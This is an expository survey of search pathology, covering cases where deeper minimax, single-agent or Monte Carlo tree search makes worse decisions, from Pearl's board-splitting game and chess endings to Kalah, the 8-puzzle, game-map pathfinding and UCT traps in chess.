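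Stockfish's developers trained the network for Stockfish 19 on hundreds of billions of positions. They say the scores for these positions came from a network made for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They also removed a second, smaller network that Stockfish 16.1 had introduced to evaluate easy positions quickly. The smaller network had performed poorly in some positions, and using the main network's evaluations instead made the engine stronger there.

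Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over its predecessor, but match results don't measure how many horizon errors remain. A comment in the code still gives the horizon effect as the reason for quiescence search. According to its release notes, Stockfish 18 handles stalemates and fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, but the notes give no figures. Fortresses are hard for any method that relies on search to expose a bad evaluation, because the stronger side can keep making harmless moves until the 50-move rule allows a draw, which can take 100 plies without a capture or pawn move.

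## Pearl's board-splitting game, where deeper search decides worse

In the chess examples so far, programs went wrong because they stopped searching too early, and another ply or two usually corrected the mistake. Around 1980, two researchers independently found games in which extra plies make the choice of move worse until the search nearly reaches the end of the game. They were Dana Nau, a doctoral student at Duke University, and Donald Beal, a London lecturer who wanted to improve his chess program.

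### Two analyses that went the wrong way

In his thesis, *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees*, Nau (1979) proved that on an infinite class of game trees, deeper search makes decisions more and more random as long as it stops short of the end of the game. His acknowledgements credit B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University with suggesting that he investigate when a search of *n* + 1 levels is better than one of *n*.

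In these trees, wherever the choice matters, the player has *m* good moves and *n* bad ones, so a random choice is right with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*). Nau states the main theorem in *Pathology on Game Trees*, a 1980 summary of the thesis. It covers evaluation functions whose errors are independent from one position to the next. For almost all of these functions, and for all but finitely many values of *m* and *n*, the chance of a correct decision approaches that of a random choice as the search gets deeper. This happens because deeper search makes it more likely that every move gets the same minimax value, and the program then has to pick one at random.

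Beal's analysis, also from 1980, tracks how often the values themselves are wrong. Every position is a win or a loss for the player to move, and each has *b* moves. A position is lost when all *b* moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, so the share of lost positions, *k*, is the same at every level of the tree if (1 − *k*)<sup>*b*</sup> = *k*. Suppose the evaluation function mislabels each position with a small probability *p*, independently of the others. The next step is to find the error rate after one ply of search.

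If the position is lost, mislabelling any one of its *b* successors makes it look won, so the error is about *bp*. If exactly one move wins, mislabelling the position after that move makes the whole position look lost, and the error is about *p*. If two or more moves win, a single mistake does no harm. Weighting these cases by how often they occur gives the new error rate:

$$
p' \approx k\cdot bp+\frac{bk^2}{1-k}\cdot p=\frac{bk}{1-k}\,p
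$$

The multiplier is 1.24 for two moves per position, 1.62 for five and 2.82 for 40. Even with two moves, an error rate of 1% grows to about 3.6% after six plies. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999), a thesis that includes an edited version of the 1980 paper, calls the result disappointing. Real programs clearly gained from searching, so something in the model had to be unrealistic, and the thesis lists six candidates.

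### The rules of the game

Nau's first trees were mathematical constructions. He then found the effect in a game that Judea Pearl had invented to analyse the efficiency of search methods.

The game starts with a square board whose squares each hold a random 1 or 0. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The second player does the same to what is left, but cuts horizontally. They take turns until a single square remains. If it holds a 1, the player who made the last move wins, and otherwise the opponent wins. A 128-by-128 board takes 14 moves. On a two-by-two board with 1s along a diagonal, the second player can always win, because either column the first player keeps contains a 1.

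A fair coin would be a poor way to fill the board. With equal numbers of 1s and 0s on average, the last player could force a win in about 98% of ten-move games. To find a better proportion, let *x* be the probability that a square holds a 1. With one move left, the last player wins unless both squares are 0, so the chance of a win is 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup>. With two moves left, the opponent chooses, and the last player has a forced win only if both halves are wins. If *x* satisfies

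$$
(1-x)^2=x
$$

then the chance is 1 − *x* with one move left and (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup>, which is *x* again, with two. It goes on alternating between these two values however large the board is. The solution is about 0.382. If the players cut the board into *b* pieces instead of two, the exponent becomes *b*, and the equation is the same as Beal's.

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, filled the boards at this rate and used the number of 1s as the evaluation function. This is sensible because a board with more 1s is more likely to be a win for the last player. He tested it only on positions where one half is a win and the other a loss, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A program that compares the counts of the two halves chooses correctly 58.8% of the time with 15 moves left, 70.1% with nine and 94.7% with three.

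That should favour deep search, because it applies the count to smaller boards, where the count is much more reliable.

### Accuracy at each depth

Nau calculated the probability of a correct decision exactly for games with up to 15 moves left. He also invented a second game for comparison. It has the same moves, winning rule and evaluation function as Pearl's, but the 1s and 0s are no longer independent. Each branch of the game tree gets +1 or −1 at random, and a square holds a 1 if the numbers along the path to it sum to more than zero. Squares that share most of their path therefore tend to match, and so do the two halves of a board. Nau called games of this kind incremental, because the strength of a position changes a little with each move, as he thought it did in chess.

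The table gives the probability of a correct decision with 14 moves left. The figures for the incremental game come from a simulation of 3,200 games.

| Search depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.877 |
| 3 | 0.586 | 0.918 |
| 5 | 0.575 | 0.936 |
| 7 | 0.567 | 0.954 |
| 9 | 0.556 | 0.966 |
| 10 | 0.542 | 0.973 |
| 11 | 0.552 | 0.979 |
| 12 | 0.501 | 0.981 |
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

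In Pearl's game, accuracy falls almost steadily as search deepens, and at depth 12 it is no better than chance. One ply deeper, the search can determine the winner from the count alone, so every decision is correct. When seven or fewer moves remain, deeper search mostly helps even in this game, so the pathology needs more moves than that to develop.

Ties cause the collapse at depth 12. The search stops at boards of four squares, where the count can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Minimax then combines these counts over 11 plies to give a value for each half of the board. At the rate of 1s that Nau used, more than 99.9% of halves get a value of exactly 2. The two moves therefore almost always tie, and the program picks one at random, even though the original counts were good indicators of who was winning each small board.

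*Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) gives the general reason why deeper search decides worse. Minimax keeps only one of every *b* values, and this removes the high and low ones. If the evaluation function has few distinct values (low granularity), only two of them are left after a few levels.

The incremental game shows that the rules and the evaluation function are not enough to make deeper search decide worse. But making the two halves similar also made the evaluation function more accurate, and either change might have helped. At depth 1, the count was already right 88% of the time, compared with 60% in Pearl's game.

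### How one ply adds error

Zuckerman and colleagues break the growth of errors down by type of position. They assume that the evaluation function only reports a win or a loss, and that it is wrong with probability *e*, independently for each position. With two moves available, the error after one ply of search depends on how many of them win:

- If both moves win, the search is wrong only if it misjudges both, which has probability *e*<sup>2</sup>.
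- If one move wins, the search is wrong if it misjudges that move and correctly sees that the other loses, which has probability *e*(1 − *e*).
- If neither move wins, misjudging either one is enough, so the probability is 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>2</sup>.

The next table applies this to Pearl's game with an evaluation function that is wrong 10% of the time. For the player to move, each option is a win with probability 0.382.

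| Winning moves available | Share of positions | Error without search | Error after one ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 14.6% | 10% | 1% |
| One | 47.2% | 10% | 9% |
| Neither | 38.2% | 10% | 19% |
| All positions | 100% | 10% | 11.7% |

Search makes the evaluation more accurate in more than 60% of positions, but the error it adds in lost positions outweighs this gain. Minimax picks the option with the highest value, so when all the options are bad, it tends to pick the one that the evaluation function has overrated.

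A second ply raises the average error to 14.1%. Decisions also get worse with depth. When a program with this evaluation function chooses between a winning half and a losing half, it is right 90% of the time at depth 1, 87% at depth 2, 86% at depth 3 and 82% at depth 4.

Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every interesting game contains positions where all the moves lose, since otherwise one player could never win. They conclude that every such game has parts where searching deeper does harm, even if it helps overall. But deeper search doesn't always do harm in a lost position. Suppose there are two losing moves, and both of the opponent's replies to each move win. A two-ply search then misjudges the position only if the evaluation function misjudges both replies to the same move. If the evaluation function has a 10% error rate, the chance of this is about 2%, compared with 10% without search.

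### Why most games escape

This suggests why it matters that neighbouring positions resemble each other. A player in a very weak position has only losing moves, and after each one the opponent usually has many ways to win, so the search has several chances to correct a single misjudged position. In Pearl's game, a position's value gives no information about its neighbours' values, so many wins and losses depend on one move.

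Beal reached the same conclusion in 1982 by adding one parameter to his model. A fraction *f* of the positions now come in families, in which all the successors of a position have the same value. The error multiplier per ply, averaged over two plies, becomes

$$
\frac{b}{1-k}\sqrt{k\,(k-f+kf)}
$$

where *k* is still the share of lost positions, recalculated for each value of *f*. With two moves per position, the multiplier is 1.24 when *f* is 0, 0.94 when it is 0.5 and 0.75 when it is 0.7, so search goes from amplifying errors to reducing them. With 16 moves, the turning point is at about 0.3. This removes the doubt about Nau's comparison, because the evaluation function starts with the same error rate in every case and only the grouping changes. In the one simple chess ending that Beal checked, *f* was at least 0.7.

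According to *Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009), Pearl accepted that similarity between siblings (positions one move from the same parent) removes the pathology, but thought real games have too little of it for this to be the whole explanation. He calculated in 1983 that in games like his own, the evaluation function's error has to fall by more than 50% with every extra ply to avoid pathology. The error of Nau's count, measured by how often it chooses the wrong half, falls more slowly, by only 3% between 15 and 14 moves left and by 46% between four and three.

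Pearl's alternative explanation was early endings, which he called traps. A chess game can end in checkmate after 20 moves or 100, but Pearl's game always lasts the same number of moves on a given board. A search that reaches the end of a game gets an exact value instead of an estimate, and deeper searches reach more endings. Pearl's analysis showed that adding endings at random throughout a pathological tree removes the pathology. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* adds that the probability of an ending at each position must exceed a certain threshold.

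*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), which dates from the 1980s, describes an experiment on this idea. Abramson noticed that a trap doesn't have to end the game, as long as the program knows its exact value. For example, if a board contains a full row of 1s, the player who cuts horizontally can always keep that row and win. A full column of 0s likewise guarantees a win for the player who cuts vertically. He therefore compared Nau's count with a version that also recognised these patterns and a diagonal of 1s.

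For each board size, Abramson generated 100 games. One player looked only at the next move while the other searched to various depths, and both used the same evaluation function. Recognising forced wins removed the pathology wherever plain counting showed it, and also helped on boards where counting behaved normally. In one 12-move game, a player searching ten moves ahead won 66 of 100 games with plain counting and 90 with the forced-win patterns.

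The evidence for traps is weaker than it sounds, because with 100 games per setting a difference of a few wins could be chance, and the patterns favoured the horizontal player. Recognising forced wins also makes the evaluation function better in general. Still, the squares on Abramson's boards were independent, so a game can avoid pathology without having similar sibling positions.

The two explanations also overlap. In an incremental game, once the path total exceeds the number of moves left, every remaining square must hold a 1. The count is then exact, which makes the board a trap in Abramson's sense. Zuckerman and colleagues report that later work treated reliably evaluated positions as a special case of local similarity, the degree to which nearby positions have similar true values. It did the same for another factor that Nau had found to remove pathology, players' ability to reach the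 same position by different routes.

Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, also proved that certain evaluation functions become pathological on any tree with enough branches per position. The function must have some minimum chance of giving its top score to any position, and the scores of other positions at the same level must not reduce that chance by more than a fixed factor. As search deepens, ties become almost certain if the minimum chance, divided by that factor, is larger than the solution of (1 − *x*)<sup>*b*</sup> = *x*, where *b* is the number of branches per position. The solution shrinks as *b* grows, from 0.382 for two branches to 0.165 for ten and 0.056 for 50. If a function gives its top score to 10% of positions, independently of one another, 22 branches are enough.

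Nau's simulations agree with this, although neither of his games meets all the conditions of the theorem. With seven moves left and two branches, searching five plies instead of one raised accuracy in Pearl's game from 0.762 to 0.811. With five branches, the deeper search lowered accuracy from 0.594 to 0.538. In the incremental game, where siblings are similar, it raised accuracy from 0.969 to 0.998 even with five branches.

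Wilson and colleagues cite a finding that if siblings are independent, the granularity (number of distinct evaluation values) needed to avoid pathology grows exponentially with the number of branches, but a fairly small number is enough if siblings are similar. Nau and colleagues found in 2010 that branching, granularity and local similarity all affect how often pathology occurs and how severe it is. Local similarity has the most support as the main reason ordinary games avoid pathology, since it also limits the damage from the other two factors.

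### Combining the values differently

If minimax loses information on the way up the tree, a program might do better with another rule. Pearl suggested treating each evaluation as the probability of a forced win and combining the probabilities as if they were independent. Under this product rule, the program's chance of winning from position *s* is

$$
P(s)=\begin{cases}
1-\prod_{s'}\bigl(1-P(s')\bigr) & \text{if the program is to move}\\
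\prod_{s'}P(s') & \text{if the opponent is to move}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose the program has two moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. After the first move, the replies leave the program with winning chances of 0.6 and 0.9. After the second, both replies leave it with 0.6. Minimax gives both moves a value of 0.6. The product rule gives 0.54 and 0.36, which breaks the tie in favor of the first move because it leaves the opponent fewer good replies.

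Nau tested the rule on Pearl's game, using the share of winning squares as the probability. With 13 moves left, the rule's accuracy rose from 0.620 at depth 1 to 0.677 at depth 11, while minimax's fell from 0.616 to 0.521. On incremental games, the two methods were within 1.3% of each other.

But the better decisions hardly affected who won. Nau had the two methods play each other in 3,200 ten-move games at each search depth. The product rule won at most 54.0% of its games, at depth 6, and only 47.8% at depth 3. A second evaluation function, meant to give better probabilities, raised the best result to 54.9%. Nau attributed this to the product rule being much more accurate only at certain points in the game. A player who benefits from an opponent's mistake still has to avoid mistakes for the rest of the game.

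Whether the product rule avoids pathology also depends on the type of evaluation function. Wilson and colleagues found that the rule was itself pathological in Pearl's game when they replaced the count with an artificial function that was wrong at random 10% of the time.

Their own method, error-minimizing minimax, tracks how likely each value is to be wrong. At every position, the program compares the estimated error of the search result with that of a direct evaluation. If the two results differ on who is winning, the program keeps the one with the smaller estimated error. If they match, it keeps the smaller error estimate.

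In one example, an evaluation function with a 10% error rate scores both replies to the program's first move as losses for the opponent. Searching to these replies gives a 19% chance of error, because a mistake about either one would change the result, so the program instead evaluates the position after the first move directly, with a 10% chance of error. After the program's second move, one reply appears to win for the opponent. Here the program uses the search result, because its chance of error is 9%, slightly lower than that of direct evaluation. The program concludes that it is winning because of the first move. This conclusion is wrong only if the program has misjudged the first move and is right that the second loses, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.91, or 9.1%. If the program had used search for the first move as well, the probability would have been 17.3%.

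Zuckerman and colleagues tried the method on 5,000 of Pearl's games, each 11 moves long, with an evaluation function that was wrong 20% of the time. At depth 7, the method made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax. The method's accuracy dipped slightly between depths 7 and 9 because the program can't always identify a position's type. The dip disappeared when they supplied the true types.

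Another test mixed the two kinds of board by refilling a share of the squares on incremental boards at random. With the artificial evaluation function, error-minimizing minimax was better than minimax on every mixture. With an evaluation based on winning squares, it was better only when about half the squares or more had been refilled. The method assumes that errors are independent, which is true of the artificial function but usually not of a natural one. When errors are dependent, the estimated error rates are wrong, and the program may rely on the wrong value.

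Beal had already proposed a simpler way to use the same idea. His consistency search stops at any position where the direct evaluation agrees with a one-ply search, and searches deeper where they disagree. If the two estimates were independent and each was wrong 10% of the time, they would agree on the wrong answer in 1% of cases. He pointed out that the capture search in chess programs works much the same way, since it stops when no capture improves on the current evaluation.

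Consistency search can use ordinary alpha-beta pruning, but the product rule and error-minimizing minimax cannot, because they need values from branches that pruning would skip. Pruning lets a program search deeper, which would only do harm in Pearl's game. In a game where deeper search helps, a program without pruning would be at a serious disadvantage.

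## Deeper search in real endgames, Kalah, sliding puzzles and pathfinding

Pearl's game was built for analysis. To test whether deeper search also makes decisions worse in games people actually play, researchers have to know which moves are correct, so they turned to chess endings and puzzles small enough to solve completely.

### A chess ending with every answer known

Sadikov and colleagues studied the endgame of king and rook against king and showed that deeper search can improve a program's moves without improving its values. Their database lists 28,056 positions with Black to move, excluding rotations and mirror images, and White never needs more than 16 moves to checkmate from a won position. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one move, so errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, and about two thirds of the noisy values were within one move of the truth.

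Searching 32 plies is normally infeasible, but the program could do it here because it could store a result for every position. It searched two plies from each one, then used the stored results as the leaf values for another two-ply search, and so on. Each extra pair of plies took about as much work as the first. The program could recognise a stalemate or a lost rook but not checkmate, so it got no exact values from lines that ended in mate.

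The values did not improve much at any noise level, and with noise above about three moves they only got worse. This happened even though the ending has both features that were supposed to prevent pathology: neighbouring positions have similar values, and White can throw away the win by losing the rook within two moves.

The improvement in White's play also depended on the noise. With noise of a quarter of a move, White played almost perfectly without any search. With noise of five moves or more, White failed to mate within the 50 moves the rules allow, however deep the search.

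### The bias from choosing the smallest value

The values got worse because they became too low. White wants the quickest mate and so picks the smallest number, which is more likely to be one that the noise has reduced. Suppose two moves have the same true value μ, and the evaluation function adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each. The smaller of the two noisy values *X* and *Y* is then, on average,

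$$
E[\min(X,Y)]=\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx\mu-0.56\,\sigma
$$

If both moves lead to mate in 10 and σ is one move, the search returns 9.44 on average, because it picks the lower of two unbiased evaluations.

Black picks the largest number, which should push the values back up. Sadikov and colleagues argue that this can't remove the bias because most of the values Black chooses from are already too low. The size of the bias also depends on how many moves each side has. If each side has two moves and all four leaves have the same true value, the result is only 0.10 standard deviations too low. In this ending, White can have up to 22 moves and Black up to eight. With 16 moves for White and four for Black, and all leaves again equal in true value, the result would be about 1.2 standard deviations too low. In real positions some moves are clearly worse than others, which reduces the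 effect.

Most of the bias appeared in the first two plies, and it was larger with more noise. When Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the average bias, the remaining error for noise below three moves fell sharply with depth and then levelled off, much as the number of wasted moves did. One would expect this if the bias shifts the scores of all moves about equally and leaves their order unchanged.

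However, the shift varies from move to move. Suppose σ is one move, and move A leaves White a single good continuation, with mate in 10. Move B leaves two good continuations, each with a true value of 10.3 (perhaps an average over several positions). The search scores A at 10 on average and B at 9.74, so it tends to choose B, which is worse. Such differences evidently did little harm in the rook ending, but they can matter elsewhere.

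### Why minimax usually helps

When two true values are equal, taking the smaller of their noisy evaluations also reduces the noise, giving a standard deviation of 0.83σ instead of σ. Luštrek explains the improvement with two sibling positions, where the player wants the one with the higher value. If the evaluation function underrates the better position, the other may score higher and make up for part of the error. The other position can also add error if its score is far too high, but this is less likely. The same correction happens at every level of the tree, so the errors at the root get smaller as the search gets deeper.

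This seems to contradict Beal's model, in which every ply increased the error. Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, traced the difference to Beal's assumption that the evaluation function confuses wins with losses equally often at every depth. They replaced wins and losses with real numbers and gave the evaluation function Gaussian noise of the same size at every depth. Sibling positions were still independent, as in Pearl's game, but the pathology disappeared.

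If every value above 0.5 counts as a win and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a position with a true value of 0.55 looks like a loss 31% of the time, compared with about 2% for one at 0.70. Minimax discards extreme values on the way up the tree, so the true values are closer together near the root and more spread out further down. A deeper search therefore evaluates fewer borderline positions and confuses wins with losses less often. In the model, this gain outweighs the errors that minimax adds.

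This explanation requires an evaluation function that can express fine differences, but not similar siblings or early endings. In *Pathology in Minimax Searching* (2007), Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues measured how fine these differences have to be. For each setting, they generated 10,000 trees with independent leaves and compared the share of wrong moves at depth 5 with the share at depth 1. The table shows the number of distinct evaluation values at which the two searches did equally well.

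| Moves per position | Distinct values needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 23 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 7 | 39 |
| 8 | 58 |
| 9 | 85 |

With fewer values than this, the deeper search made more mistakes. In his doctoral thesis, *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih*, Luštrek (2007) explains that minimax narrows the range of values in a tree more quickly when there are many moves and more slowly when siblings are similar. But in one of the ways that Kaluža and colleagues built their trees, full similarity between siblings removed the pathology only when positions had few moves.

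### Chess endings and Kalah

In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) tested branching, granularity and local similarity together, first in artificial trees and then in two chess endings, the African board game Kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. They divided the share of correct decisions at one depth by the share at the next depth, so a ratio above 1 means that the extra ply led to fewer correct decisions. In the artificial trees, all three factors had effects in the same direction as in the trees of Kaluža and colleagues.

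Zuckerman and colleagues report that deeper search helped overall in the chess endings, but that between 5.5% and 9.2% of the positions were pathological, meaning a program would have done better to search less. A program usually can't identify these positions.

Kalah is played with seeds in rows of pits. A player picks up all the seeds in one pit and drops them one at a time into the pits that follow, trying to collect as many as possible in a store. The result here was stronger, because deeper search made decisions worse throughout the game when there were enough moves to choose from. No one had found this in a real game before.

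However, the experimenters changed the rules. They stopped the game after a fixed number of moves, let players choose an empty pit (which amounts to passing) and left out the extra turn for a player whose last seed lands in the store. A fixed length removes the early endings that Pearl thought protected ordinary games from pathology, so the result may not apply to Kalah as people play it.

Zuckerman and colleagues later used the same changed rules to compare minimax with error-minimizing minimax, which keeps a direct evaluation when it seems more reliable than the search result. The two methods played each other at equal search depths, with 10,000 games per depth, and error-minimizing minimax won more often at every depth. This suggests that minimax was losing useful information in Kalah, but it doesn't show that a deeper minimax search would have lost to a shallower one. Error-minimizing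 minimax also relied on an assumed error rate of 20%, found by trial and error.

### Search without an opponent

The 8-puzzle is a sliding-tile puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one empty square on a three-by-three grid. The aim is to put the tiles in order in as few moves as possible. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, all within 31 moves of the solution. Nau and colleagues found that 19.7% of positions were pathological, a larger share than in the chess endings.

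A puzzle has no opponent, so the search takes the smallest estimated cost at every level instead of alternating between the largest and smallest values. Researchers in this area call the evaluation function a heuristic and usually want it to be admissible and consistent. An admissible heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. With a consistent heuristic, the estimated total cost (the steps already taken plus the estimated remainder) never falls along a path.

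These properties don't guarantee that looking further ahead will help. In 2003 Vadim Bulitko and colleagues published a counterexample, a tiny tree with two first steps. The better one leads to a total cost of 1 and the other to a total cost of 1.02. After the better step, one continuation keeps the total cost at 1 and the other makes it far higher. After the worse step, both continuations have almost the same cost. The heuristic's estimate for each state is a random number between the estimate for the state before it and the state's own true cost, which makes the heuristic admissible and consistent. *Pathology in Single-Agent Search* (Luštrek, 2005) reports that the search picks the wrong first step 46.1% of the time when it looks one step ahead and 48.6% of the time when it looks two steps ahead.

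The cause is an uneven bias, as with moves A and B in the rook ending. A two-step search gives each first step the lower of the two estimates that follow it. After the better first step, the worse continuation usually has a high estimate, so it rarely affects the result. After the worse first step, either estimate may be the lower one, so taking the minimum biases the result further downward. The extra step of search therefore makes the worse first step look better by comparison.

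Luštrek tested this by changing the cost of the expensive continuation, which left the one-step error at 46.1%. When the continuation cost 1, the same as the one beside it, the two-step error fell to 42.6% and the pathology disappeared. When it cost 3, the two-step error rose to 50.7%, slightly worse than chance. The gap between the true costs of the two first steps also matters, because the bias is unlikely to reverse their order if the gap is large enough. In this tree, a wrong choice raises the cost by only 2%.

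Piltaver, Luštrek and Gams (2007), in *Search Pathology of 8-Puzzle*, measured the average effect of deeper search in the real 8-puzzle. They calculated the exact distance to the solution from every position, added noise, and compared searches of one and five moves. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5, to match the errors of a standard heuristic that adds up how far each tile is from its place. The deeper search made more wrong decisions when the heuristic had fewer than 10 distinct values, but fewer when it had 10 or more. This improvement is an average, so it is compatible with pathology in a fifth of the positions.

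They also invented variants of the puzzle with different permitted moves and found slightly less pathology where neighbouring positions were more similar. They couldn't isolate the effect of the number of moves, because the variants also differed in other ways, such as the length of the longest solution.

In *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search*, Tavčar (2012) varied the three factors separately in artificial trees, using 10,000 trees for each combination. Similarity between siblings had the largest effect in these trees. In randomly generated mazes, too, pathology became milder as neighbouring positions became more similar.

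### Pathfinding on computer-game maps

A game may have to move hundreds of characters at once, with only a few milliseconds to plan all their routes. Instead of computing complete paths, each character can plan a short distance and start walking. Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding*, studied one method for this, Learning Real-Time Search, on maps from commercial games. Each map is a grid in which characters can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares unless an obstacle blocks them. With a search depth of *d*, the method repeats four steps:

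1. Examine all the squares within *d* moves.
2. For each square at the edge of this area, add the cost of getting there to the estimated distance from there to the goal.
3. If the lowest total is higher than the estimate stored for the current square, raise that estimate to match.
4. Walk all the way to the edge square with the lowest total, then search again.

The initial estimate is the distance the character would have to walk if there were no obstacles, so it is often too low. The third step corrects this gradually. A character behind a wall may walk back and forth, but each visit raises the estimates nearby until the way around the wall looks shorter.

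The first experiment used 1,000 random problems on five maps, with depths from 1 to 10. The best single depth turned out to be 1:

| Search depth | Average path length | Squares examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175.4 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 226.4 | 29.0 |
| 5 | 227.4 | 87.0 |
| 8 | 199.6 | 126.4 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 146.3 |

A depth-10 search examined almost 19 times as many squares per move as a depth-1 search and still produced longer paths. In nearly 62% of the problems, the path got longer at least once when the depth increased by one. *Thinking Too Much*, also by Luštrek and Bulitko, reports a figure of 92.8% for a second set of problems, in which the start was always 90 to 100 units from the goal. One small increase among nine comparisons is enough for a problem to be counted, so the average path lengths are better evidence that the extra search did harm.

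The maps themselves were hardly to blame. Luštrek and Bulitko placed the character on every square in turn and checked only its first move, without any learning. On just 3.9% of the squares did some depth choose an optimal move where the next depth did not. Most of the pathology therefore had to come from what happened over the course of a journey. They changed one part of the method at a time and counted the problems in which the share of wrong moves rose at least once with depth:

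| Version of the experiment | Pathological problems |
|---|---|
| Normal method | 93.7% |
| Moves judged without the learned estimates | 70.4% |
| New search after every move | 34.7% |
| First moves only, from squares on the character's path | 23.2% |
| First moves only, from random squares | 16.9% |

The largest reduction came from searching after every move. In the normal method, a character that searches ten moves ahead then makes ten moves before searching again, while a character that searches one move ahead searches again after every move. Each deep search is better informed, but the shallow search happens ten times as often, which removes much of the advantage of depth.

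Learning had a similar effect. Characters with a shallow search get stuck more often and return to places where they have already corrected the estimates, so they benefit more from the corrections than characters with a deep search. To even this out, Luštrek and Bulitko updated every square inside the search area instead of only the current one. Paths became 2.5 to 4.3 times shorter at depths above 1, but 93.3% of the problems were still pathological because the advantage of shallow searches had grown.

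Part of the remaining pathology was probably chance. When any increase in the share of wrong moves counted as pathology, 42.2% of the first set of problems were pathological on random squares. When Luštrek and Bulitko ignored increases of up to 9%, that fell to 4.3%. For complete journeys, the same change lowered the figure only from 61.5% to 57.7%, so the effect there was not just noise.

They also tried a pessimistic heuristic, one that overestimates the distance, by reversing the direction of every error while keeping its size. A search for the lowest estimate tends to find the squares that an optimistic heuristic has underestimated most, and a larger search area contains more of them. With a pessimistic heuristic, the lowest estimates are usually the most accurate. Paths became 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter, and the share of pathological problems fell to 86.1%, although severe cases became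 more common. Piltaver and colleagues likewise found less pathology with pessimistic heuristics in the 8-puzzle. In both studies, the experimenters built the pessimistic heuristic from the true distances, which a real program wouldn't have.

### Choosing the depth for each place

Searching after every move made the paths 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at depths above 1, but required examining up to 4.5 times as many squares per problem. Luštrek and Bulitko's other remedy was to vary the depth. If the character used the best depth for each of the 1,000 problems in the first set, the average path length was 107.9, compared with 175.4 at a fixed depth of 1.

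On one map with 8,743 squares and a single goal, a fixed depth of 1 gave an average path length of 253.2. Choosing the best depth for each starting square reduced this to 132.4, and adjusting the depth at each move to the character's current square reduced it to 113.3. This last method examined only 34 squares per move, about as many as a fixed search of depth 2 or 3.

The difficulty is knowing the best depth in advance. Luštrek and Bulitko found it by running the method at all ten depths from every square. A game would need this information for every possible goal as well, which on this map means more than 76 million pairs of squares. They reduced the work by merging neighbouring squares into regions and storing one depth for each region:

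| Regions on the map | Average path length |
|---|---|
| 8,743 (every square separate) | 113.3 |
| 783 | 129.2 |
| 296 | 133.4 |
| 58 | 169.3 |
| 12 | 235.7 |
| 4 | 253.2 |

With 58 regions, the path was still a third shorter than with the best fixed depth, and the program needed the best depth for only 0.004% of the pairs. With four regions the benefit disappeared, because the squares within a region no longer had much in common. The calculation also assumes that the map is known in advance and doesn't change. If a door closes or another character blocks a corridor, the stored depths may no longer be the best.

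## Monte Carlo tree search that gets worse with more simulations

Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed depth, so a program looks further ahead by running more simulations. UCT finds the right move in the limit, but with the number of simulations a program can run in practice, it can overlook a loss only a few plies away, and in some artificial games its choices get worse as that number grows.

### Short forced losses in chess

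Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, investigated why UCT did well in Go but badly in chess. They defined a level-*k* trap as a position in which a player has just made a mistake that lets the opponent force a win within *k* plies. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves and then wins on the next turn, whatever the player replies. A minimax search of *k* + 1 plies from the position before the mistake always reveals it.

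Traps are common in chess. In 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of the positions after 47 plies allowed a move into a trap of level 5 or less. Traps are rare in Go until late in the game, because players win by territory rather than by capturing one piece.

Ramanujan and colleagues then let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap. The table shows UCT's estimates for one position of each kind, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The correct value of the trap move is −1.

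| Trap level | UCT's best move | Minimax's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT always ranked the trap move last, but at level 5 that move scored only 0.01 below the best one. Even when the search started inside a level-5 trap, UCT's estimate stayed above −0.15 after ten times as much work as minimax needed. UCT spent nearly 70% of its time more than five plies deep, although the opponent could win within five plies.

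A better evaluation function didn't solve the problem. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) replaced random playouts with GNU Chess's evaluation function. The new version easily beat ordinary UCT, but with 50,000 simulations it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same function. The paper also looked for "soft traps", mistakes that lose a large advantage rather than the game, and found at least one in 52% of 50 grandmaster games.

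### How averaging hides a refutation

Suppose a move allows the opponent 30 replies, of which one wins at once and 29 lead to level positions. Minimax gives the move a value of −1. After UCT has tried each reply once, the average is −0.03. UCT then returns to the winning reply more and more often, so the average soon falls towards −1 when the refutation is this short.

If the refutation needs a second accurate move, the search won't rate the winning reply above ordinary moves until it has also found the right follow-up to each of the player's possible defences. Ramanujan and colleagues found that, in artificial trees with planted winning plans, UCT's search time grew exponentially with the depth of the decisive moves.

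The results from before the discovery also remain in the average. If *n* simulations through a reply have averaged *v* for the opponent, and every later simulation is a win worth +1, the number of further simulations needed to raise the average to τ is

$$
m=n\,\frac{\tau-v}{1-\tau}
$$

After 10,000 simulations with an average of 0, it takes another 23,333 wins to reach 0.7.

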